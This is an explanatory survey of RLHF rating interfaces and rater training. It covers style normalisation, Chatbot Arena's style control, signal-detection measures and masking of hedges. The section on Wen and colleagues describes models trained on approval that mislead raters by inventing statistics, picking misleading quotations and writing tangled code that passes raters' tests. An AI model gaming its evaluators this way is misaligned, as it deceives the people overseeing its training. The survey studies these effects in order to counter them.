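# Rating interfaces and rater training that separate presentation from content

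## How polish earns approval and how a remedy is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. These people, called raters, work in a rating interface, a screen that shows a question with one or more answers and asks for a verdict, a score or a choice. Their training consists of guidelines, practice items and feedback on their verdicts. The design of both the interface and the training affects what a model learns, because raters often approve wrong answers that are fluent, confident and tidily formatted. A model that learns from this approval produces more answers like them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing what raters see, what they have to do or what they know beforehand.

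### From a rating to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human judgments of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, the first model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers need the reward model because having people judge every answer in a training run would cost too much.

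The reward model learns whatever predicts approval. If raters tend to favour assertive wording, it will score assertive wording higher, including in answers that no person ever reads. The optimisation algorithm receives only the score, which does not show how much of it came from correctness and how much from wording.

RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks answers to, for example, mathematics problems. Human ratings therefore matter most where no program can check the answer. Lambert also describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style, turning a correct but awkward text generator into something people want to use. Developers thus want raters to reward good presentation to some extent, but problems arise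 when developers also treat the same ratings as evidence that an answer is true.

### Presentation and content

Presentation is the form of an answer: its length, formatting, tone, fluency, expressed confidence and display of citations. Content is what the answer asserts, argues or leaves out, and whether it is correct and useful. Most cases are easy to sort, such as bold type (presentation) or a wrong date (content).

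Some differences between answers are harder to classify as presentation or content. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and one answer reads "Three to four days" while another reads "Probably three to four days." The word "probably" expresses a level of confidence, which falls under presentation, but it also changes the claim by indicating that the figure may not hold in every case. An editor who deleted it to make the two answers look alike would change what the second one asserts.

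Presentation and content also tend to be correlated in real rating data. Lambert compares two answers to a question about better sleep. The first is one plain sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The second has headings, numbered lists and bold type, and also adds advice on morning light, alcohol and when to see a clinician. A rater who prefers the second may be responding to the layout or to the extra advice, and researchers cannot tell which from the vote alone.

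### What happened when a model trained on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had human raters judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, then compared the raters' verdicts with gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on whether each answer is right.

Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had decided which option was correct. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

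Wen and colleagues screened their raters and paid them more for correct verdicts. They hired 45 freelancers for the reading questions, including teachers, writers and editors, and kept the 35 who did acceptably in a practice round. For the programs they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. Raters had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests on the programs. A correct verdict on a question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Pay for a program ranged from $9 for a confident correct verdict to $1 for a confident wrong one. Raters did not know which version of the model had written an answer. They rated their confidence that it was right on a five-step scale, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

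The researchers trained the question-answering model against two rewards. A task-specific reward model imitated human verdicts on arguments about such passages. A general one imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule mimicked the raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

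| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Wen and colleagues computed it only on items that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the number of mistakes cannot explain the rise. They also found that correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

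Laziness does not explain the result either. Raters used their full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds) than on the earlier ones (540 seconds). The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs.

The right remedy depends on how the trained models won approval. On the reading questions, the model invented statistics and picked misleading quotations. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the earlier version, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. On the programs, it wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters tended to write a few tests instead of reading the logic. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the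 earlier model's attempt. Smooth argument and unreadable code are at least partly matters of presentation, but an invented statistic is content, which reformatting can't remove.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the model for true correctness. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards.

There are serious doubts about how far this result generalizes. The models were small, with seven billion parameters each, and dated from 2023, and the training had faults that the paper did not disclose. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens before the model saw them. When they checked the shortened texts with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it classified about 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to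 answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. Under these conditions the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When the critics reran the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the general-reward setting by giving both models the full stories, using a newer answering model (Llama 3.1) and adding written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming tasks, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

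The original team defends the design in a reply included in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates real supervision, in which people have no time to check long sources.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models at this rate. It weakens the finding about raters less, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and the faults are in how the answers were produced, not in how people judged them. Screened raters with the passage on screen and money at stake still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model trained for little besides plausibility. That is probably close to a worst case, which is the right kind for testing an interface.

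Newer work supports parts of these findings but does not replicate them. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top evaluator rating to more than 80%, while misleading language also became more frequent. On political questions, for example, weasel words rose by about 9.8%. These figures describe the answers' wording, not anyone's ability to catch mistakes. In experiments reported in *Confirmation Bias*, people grew more confident in a system's answers after doing online research, even when the answers were wrong. Its reanalysis of earlier work suggests that people often answer for themselves when they know the answer and defer to the model when they do not. If so, polish can influence raters most when they do not know the answer themselves.

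### Telling better judgment from harsher judgment

Measuring whether a new interface lowers the false positive rate is not enough, because raters can lower that rate by approving less of everything.

Suppose raters judge 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. With the ordinary interface, they approve 51 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. They also correctly reject 16 wrong answers, so their accuracy is 67%. Suppose a warning then makes them stricter, and they approve 42 right answers and 16 wrong ones. False positives fall by a third, which would make the warning look effective if nothing else were reported, but the raters also reject nine more right answers, and their accuracy is 66%. A second remedy helps them see the errors. They still approve 51 right answers but only 16 wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 75%.

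Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates the two effects. It uses the hit rate, here the share of right answers that raters approve, together with the false positive rate. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, sensitivity is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

and the criterion, which captures readiness to approve, is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)].

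The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. A rater with a higher d' tells right answers from wrong ones more reliably, and a d' of zero means approval is unrelated to correctness. A negative c means the rater is lenient, and c rises as the rater becomes stricter.

| | Hit rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
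|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | 85% | 60% | 67% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Harsher raters | 70% | 40% | 66% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Real remedy | 85% | 40% | 75% | 1.29 | −0.39 |

The sum is 1.04 − 0.25 for the ordinary interface and 0.52 + 0.25 for the harsher raters, or about 0.78 for both. The warning changed how much the raters approved but not how well they spotted errors.

Accuracy was a fair measure in this example only because of the mix of right and wrong answers. With 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the same hit and false positive rates, the ordinary interface would score 58% and the harsher raters 64%. The warning would appear to improve accuracy by six points, even though d' would be unchanged. Developers may still want stricter raters if wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections, but they can achieve this without a new interface by telling raters to approve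 only when they are sure.

Some researchers already test for this. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts learned to recognise AI-generated images from a session that showed 50 of them and only seven real ones. That imbalance could have taught them to call everything fake, but d' rose by 0.36 while the criterion shifted by a small and statistically insignificant 0.12. The task used images, but the same check applies directly to written answers.

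The same arithmetic can change how a published result is interpreted. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer approved 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. These rates were 67.7% and 46.9% with arguments for and against the answer, and 75.0% and 54.0% with the model's full reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved discrimination and that the traces merely persuaded people. But d' calculated from their rates is 0.16 for the bare answer, 0.54 for the two-sided arguments and 0.57 for the trace. On this measure the trace helped as much as the arguments, although it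 also made people more lenient. With about 25 participants per condition judging eight problems each, even the largest difference in d' is less than two standard errors, so the study is too small to rank the formats with any confidence.

All of this depends on a gold label, which many questions lack. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that on contested matters of value, raters often make up a view on the spot or answer without having one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Researchers cannot compute a hit rate for such prompts. They can measure discrimination on reading questions, programs and exam problems, where the right answer is established, but they have to argue separately that a gain there would carry over to the open-ended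 questions that raters also judge.

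## Rewriting answers into one style, or correcting votes for style

If polish sways raters, developers can use style normalisation, in which a person or a program rewrites all the answers into one neutral style before anyone judges them. Developers can also leave the answers as they are, estimate how much length and formatting influenced the votes, and correct for that influence. Rewriting may change what an answer asserts. Correcting the votes avoids that risk, but raters still see the polished text while they decide.

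### Research ideas in a common style

The best-documented use of style normalisation with human experts is in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared proposals by 49 researchers in natural language processing with proposals by an AI system on the same topics. A panel of 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where any proposal came from. They spent about half an hour on each review and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality.

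People and language models write differently, so reviewers might have scored the writing instead of the idea. To prevent this, Si and colleagues gave the human writers and the AI system the same worked example and the same template, with fields for the title, problem statement, motivation, proposed method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. Such a template also changes the content, because a terse writer has to spell out how the experiment would run.

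A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. It was told to change only wording and formatting, by replacing casual phrases with formal vocabulary, numbering sections and making bullet points consistent. It was not allowed to drop any detail, including examples in brackets, or to rename any method or dataset. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The first author also checked every human proposal to make sure the rewrite had kept its content.

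These checks suggest that the reviewers could not easily have favoured or penalised a proposal because it came from a machine. But a small test leaves some doubt. For example, if the experts had made 40 guesses and got 20 right, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

The study was not designed to test whether restyling also helped reviewers judge the ideas more accurately. Every reviewer saw restyled text, so there was no comparison group, and no one had tried the ideas, so there were no correct scores to check the reviewers' scores against. The reviewers also agreed little with each other. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves picked the same proposals as the best and worst. Agreement was 56.1%, against 50% by chance. The same measure gives 66.0% for reviewers at the machine-learning conference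 NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for submissions on language models to another, ICLR, in 2024, although those reviewers could also look at experimental results.

Some differences in presentation probably remained as well. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI proposals 1,186, and a rewriter that must keep every detail cannot close most of that gap. It also could not tone down the names of methods, and a grand name can make an ordinary method sound original. One proposal was titled "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", and another "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context".

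### What the restyled ratings predicted

The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, by 5.64 to 4.84. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then tested how much such ratings changed once the ideas were carried out. They assigned 43 of the ideas at random to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new panel of 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing which ideas had come from the AI.

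| | Score as a proposal | Score after the experiments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, although with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The correlation between scores before and after the experiments was mostly weak.

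So experts who read anonymous proposals in a uniform style still overrated one group by almost two points out of ten, which limits what one can expect from style normalisation. Reviewers of the AI proposals had complained that many were vague about implementation or relied on unrealistic assumptions. A faithful rewriter has to leave such faults of content in place, and the reviewers evidently did not lower their scores enough for them. The result does not show that the rewriting failed, since reviewers of the original texts might have done worse, and the second panel had evidence that the first one lacked.

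### The same text in two forms

To test whether a uniform style improves judgment, researchers need to have the same text judged in two forms. Educational testing has a long history of such experiments because schools once had to grade handwritten and typed essays side by side. Powers, Fowles, Farnum and Ramsey (1994) typed up students' handwritten essays and had their typed essays copied out by hand. The handwritten versions scored higher, whichever form the student had originally used. When the researchers revised the scorers' training to address this and repeated the experiment, the gap shrank. Russell and Tao (2004) found the same effect in schoolchildren's essays and also used extra training to counter it.

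The lower scores for typed essays are surprising because typed essays look neater. One explanation is that spelling mistakes stand out more in print and that a typed essay looks shorter. Typing up every essay treats students alike, but it may also make scorers stricter with everyone. A uniform style can therefore shift the scorers' criterion without raising d'.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested restyled text against gold labels, but with an AI judge instead of human raters. The researchers collected 224 answers by high-school students to mathematics exam questions, which experts had graded step by step. AI judges graded these answers much less accurately than AI-written solutions to the same problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the mean squared error was 2.96 on the students' answers and 1.24 on the AI-written ones. Students write less tidily than language models,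 which might have caused the larger errors.

Mao and colleagues therefore took 72 student answers on which the judge had missed the expert's score by at least two points. They rewrote each answer in a standard format, keeping its reasoning, and had the judge grade it again. The judge was still at least two points off on 64 of the 72 (88.9%). Of the other eight, it matched the expert's score exactly on two.

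Even this small improvement may overstate the benefit of rewriting. The researchers had picked answers that the judge had graded badly, so some scores would probably have moved closer to the expert's if the judge had graded the original text a second time. They also did not restyle answers that the judge had graded well, so the experiment cannot show whether rewriting introduces new mistakes. The judge's errors seem to come mostly from failing to follow unusual reasoning. People can follow such reasoning. When a second human grader marked 50 of the answers, the two graders gave the same score on 82% of them and never differed by two points or more.

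### How a rewriter changes content

Typing up an essay doesn't change its words, but a language model that rewrites an answer makes many small choices that affect its meaning, some of which correct errors. Suppose an answer dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1684, and the rewriter changes the date to 1648. The rater approves the rewritten answer, and the developer records the approval as a rating of the original. The reward model is then trained on an example in which a wrong date earned a good rating.

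Si and colleagues instructed the rewriter to make one such repair by replacing any older version of the language models Claude or LLaMA mentioned in a proposal with the latest one. This made sense for comparing ideas, because an outdated model is easy to swap, but it meant reviewers could not mark a proposal down for planning to use one.

A rewriter can also remove information that a rater would want. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to compare research proposals from their own system, IdeaSpark, with proposals from three simpler set-ups. They converted every proposal into a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method section of 449 to 866 words, ranges taken from published conference papers. Every method section also had to contain equations with explanations, so that no proposal would look more technical than the others. That rule affects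 content too, since an equation commits its author to something definite. The word limits still allow one method section to be nearly twice as long as another.

IdeaSpark's proposals also contained notes that marked design choices as unresolved. In a pilot with five research topics, leaving these notes in lowered IdeaSpark by roughly one place in the ranking and put it behind a language model that used no special method. Removing them restored its lead. Zhao and colleagues removed the notes from the main comparison, where IdeaSpark came first on 88 of 100 topics. They regard the notes as messages to the author and point out that no other set-up produced any. But an unresolved design choice is a fact about the proposal, and a reviewer judging whether the method would work has reason to want it. Five topics are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the pilot shows that a decision about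 what counts as presentation can change the winner. The same problem arises with hedges that accurately express doubt, discussed in the next section.

Finally, a rewriter can add material of its own. In *Caesar*, Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2026) tested a system that explores the web and writes creative answers to open-ended challenges, such as applying the structure of calculus to cooking. Twenty-three human raters compared its answers with those of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Research. To keep length and layout from distracting the raters, the researchers had a language model condense every answer into two paragraphs. The first summed up the main idea in two or three sentences, and the second argued for the answer's creativity in three or four. The raters chose Caesar's answer in 63 of 112 comparisons.

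If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The total also combines very different results from the five challenges. Raters preferred Caesar by 20 to 2 on the cooking question and Gemini by 18 to 5 on another.

The rewriting equalised length and layout, but it also added persuasive text to an experiment meant to get past the surface of the answers. The rewriter had instructions to "write to persuade a skeptical reader", so more than half of what the raters read was advocacy that neither system had written. A capable rewriter can find a good argument for a weak idea, which would make the two answers look more alike than they were. The rewriter also chose which idea in each answer was the most important, and the raters never saw the rest.

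### Why it is hard to change only one feature

A rewriter that aims for neutrality must change length, tone and layout at once without changing the content. Changing a single feature should be easier. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to measure which features appeal to reward models, AI judges and people. They looked at length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

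In their method, a language model rewrites an ordinary answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by filling it with jargon, and then rewrites that version to remove the exaggeration. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would be misleading, because the model also makes other changes, such as correcting grammar or adding phrases it often uses. Both rewrites are subject to these changes, so their effects should cancel out.

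They did this for 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. AI judges preferred the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. However, people liked lists nearly as much as the reward models did, so a developer who strips out all lists as decoration would remove something that many readers want.

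The second rewrite cannot cancel a change that comes with the feature itself. One of the researchers' examples is a question about the benefits of exercise. The short answer lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The longer version, which is supposed to be only wordier, also recommends jogging or cycling, gives a minimum of 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. As with Lambert's two answers about sleep, a preference for the longer version may reflect the length or the extra advice. Vagueness has the opposite problem, since an answer can hardly become vaguer without losing information.

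If a rewriter cannot make an answer longer without adding facts, it will probably also struggle to make one shorter without losing facts, which is a problem for style normalisation. Comparing two rewrites helps researchers estimate the average effect of a feature, but a rater needs to see a faithful version of one particular answer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models directly. They took pairs of answers from existing training data, exaggerated a feature such as length or jargon in the answer people had rejected, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by about four or five points for both lists and flattery. The models had not been more biased than people on those two features beforehand,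 so the training overcorrected them.

### Adjusting the votes

Chatbot Arena exists to record what people think of a model's actual output, so it could not easily restyle the answers they compare. In 2024 its researchers began to correct the ranking for style instead. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the procedure, which they call style control, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

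The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a single number for its strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ, the style coefficient, measures how strongly that feature affects votes in general. A computer finds the strengths and style coefficients that together best predict all the votes.

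The differences are relative. For length,

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and the other features follow the same pattern. This reflects how readers notice length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens look about equally long, and z₁ is only 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also differ by 20, but one is twice as long as the other, and z₁ is 0.33.

Suppose model A has a strength of 0.30 and model B a strength of 0.50. A writes 600 tokens with nine bold passages, and B writes 200 tokens with three. Neither uses headers or lists. The calculation below uses invented style coefficients of 0.60 for length and 0.10 for bold type.

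| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Length in tokens | 600 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Bold passages | 9 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Total | | | | | +0.15 |

The predicted chance that A wins is σ(0.15), or about 54%. If both answers had the same length and formatting, only the −0.20 would remain, and A would win about 45% of the time. If this comparison is typical of the two models, the ordinary ranking puts A ahead of B, and the style-controlled ranking reverses their order.

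The method can separate strength from style because the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. If many models tend to win more often when their answer is longer, the method attributes that advantage to length. A model that always writes at great length provides little such evidence, so its correction depends mainly on how users responded to length in comparisons between other models.

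When Li and colleagues applied style control to the real votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models from OpenAI and xAI, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third. Length had a far larger effect than any of the formatting features.

### Tone and emoji

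Formatting and length are easy to count, but an answer can also please people by sounding cheerful. In 2025 Arena, the organisation behind the site, added the number of emoji and a measure of tone. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and sorted the chatbot's tone into one of five classes from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the resulting ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. (A later section deals with models that developers tune to win such rankings.)

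Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost on average to every other tone except negative. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models tend to write positive answers.

Tone is sometimes part of what a user asks for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them and prefer one that does so wholeheartedly. A polite answer fails at that task. Using a single coefficient for each tone applies the same adjustment to these requests as to others, such as a question about tax law.

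Arena said it would extend the tone correction to all categories of its ranking. Developers of automatic benchmarks, where an AI judge replaces the voters, have adopted similar corrections. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version, and Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, name answer length as a possible source of bias in their own AI-judged benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto.

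### What a corrected vote leaves out

Style control corrects only for measured features. These have expanded from length and formatting to include emoji and tone, but they do not include fluency, expressed confidence or the consistency of an argument. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, answers won approval with invented statistics and smooth reasoning. If such an answer matched its rival in length, headers and cheerfulness, style control would make no correction.

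The correction also works on averages, so it lowers the rank of a model that has gained from long answers but cannot identify the individual votes that length decided. If a user chose a wrong answer because it looked thorough, that vote is still in the data. The correction is good enough for ranking models, but less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a particular answer is correct. Because Chatbot Arena has no gold labels for most of its questions, nobody can calculate whether style control brings the ranking closer to the truth.

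Length causes the most serious problem, because longer answers are sometimes better. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that explains its steps is both longer and more likely to be right. If users choose such answers for their quality, the calculation records only that longer answers win and counts the whole effect as style.

In the example above, length contributed 0.30 to A's total. Suppose 0.20 of that came from useful explanation and only 0.10 from a liking for long text. On substance, A would then deserve −0.20 + 0.20 = 0, equal to B. Style control would wrongly rank A 0.20 below B, and the ordinary ranking would wrongly put it 0.15 ahead. A developer cannot tell from the votes alone how the 0.30 divides between the two causes, so comparing the rankings shows how much length affects the result but not which ranking to believe.

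Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and propose randomised trials as a next step. A trial could show some users a short version of an answer and others a long one. The long version would have to add no new information, and the exercise example from Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that writing one is harder than it sounds.

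## Hiding confidence, hedges and citations from raters

Masking hides a few kinds of words and marks from raters and leaves the rest of the answer as the model wrote it. A developer might mask certainty words such as "definitely", hedges such as "I think", citation marks, and the model's name or description. Style control, by contrast, leaves raters looking at the polished text, and a full rewrite can change what an answer asserts.

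A mask only hides text, so unlike a rewriter, it cannot correct a date or add an argument. The developer can check a list of everything the mask hid, and the interface can reveal the hidden text later. But a mask does not hide differences in length, layout or fluency.

### Factual errors in assertive answers

The best evidence for masking comes from an experiment on tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to do one of four things: respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", be cautious and uncertain, use technical language, or use short words suitable for a child. The experiment produced 1,500 answers, including a baseline set written without a hidden instruction.

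Crowdworkers marked which kinds of error each answer contained. Under their guidelines, they were to check Wikipedia or Google when judging factual errors. A separate group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
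|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers reported factual errors twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported them about two thirds less often. Crowdworkers reported 57% as many factual errors as the researchers in cautious answers, but only 9% as many in assertive ones. They also missed more cases where an assertive answer misrepresented the user's request. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors they reported.

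The researchers' own figures are rough. They checked at most 60 answers per instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% represent about 6 and 14 answers. They also knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

The experiment suggests that masking is worth trying but does not test it, because the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The share of refusals, which the table leaves out, rose from 3.5% to 24%. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious model replied that it knew little about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. With the hedge masked, a rater would still see instructions for the wrong drink.

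### What a mask has to find

Models express confidence in many ways. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, collected 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of uncertainty from model answers. They needed six rounds of manual checking before their automatic rules found such expressions with more than 90% accuracy.

A language model can also search for the hedges. The prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes examples such as "1964 is what comes to mind", where a mask could leave just the year. Another example is just an explanation that the model lacks the information and cannot answer with certainty, so masking it would leave the rater nothing to judge.

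Some words look like hedges but limit the claim itself. In "Symptoms usually clear within a week", "usually" describes how often this happens, and removing it makes a different and probably false claim. Researchers can also mistake such words for hedges. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), AI judges scored hedged answers to job interview questions lower than confident ones, by 2.44 to 3.74 for Llama 3.3 70B. But one hedged answer includes the claim that Big-O notation, a way to describe an algorithm's efficiency, *mainly* concerns the worst case. The confident version drops "mainly", so the two answers make different claims.

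Deleting a hedge without a trace also makes an answer look more certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the openings of an assistant's answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked them to either rely on the assistant or look up the capital. Participants relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. A mask should therefore leave a visible block that looks the same for hedges and certainty words, so that raters cannot tell which it covers.

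Hiding every expression of certainty or uncertainty may still leave most of an answer's confidence in place. When Zhou and colleagues put plain questions to models from 2023, only 5% of the answers contained any such expression. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human advisers used hedging words about 40% more often than AI models did. An answer can also sound authoritative without any certainty words. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, for example, the model began one of the assertive sloe gin recipes by introducing itself as a "helpful and knowledgeable assistant".

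### The name and description of the model

Hiding the model's name is the least controversial kind of masking, because the name is not part of the answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much people's opinions of a model depend on what they are told about it. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. For a third of participants, the page described the model they would actually use. For another third it described a stronger model, and for the rest a weaker one.

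| Rating before use | Described as stronger | Described accurately | Described as weaker | Strongest against weakest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | d = 0.43 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | d = 0.66 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, so these are moderate effects. The gap had narrowed but not closed after the three tasks, though Morabito and colleagues do not report an effect size for what remained. The model's true capability had a significant effect on the quality of the finished work, as scored by an AI judge, but the description had no significant effect. How much people changed their opinion of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and on how capable they felt when working with it, and was unrelated to the quality of their work.

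These ratings are of whole models, so they do not show that a famous name makes raters approve more wrong answers. Still, raters do not need the name, and Wen's team and Si's team both hid the source of the answers or proposals in their studies. Morabito and colleagues point out that hiding the name works only if people cannot recognise the model from its output.

### Judging the same answers with and without markers

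No published experiment appears to compare human raters using a masking interface with raters using an ordinary one. The closest is a small test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). The researchers prepared three versions of 100 short answers to factual questions: one plain, one with an expression of certainty and one with a hedge. A different group of three people judged each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both the plain and the certain answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones, a difference of one verdict out of 300.

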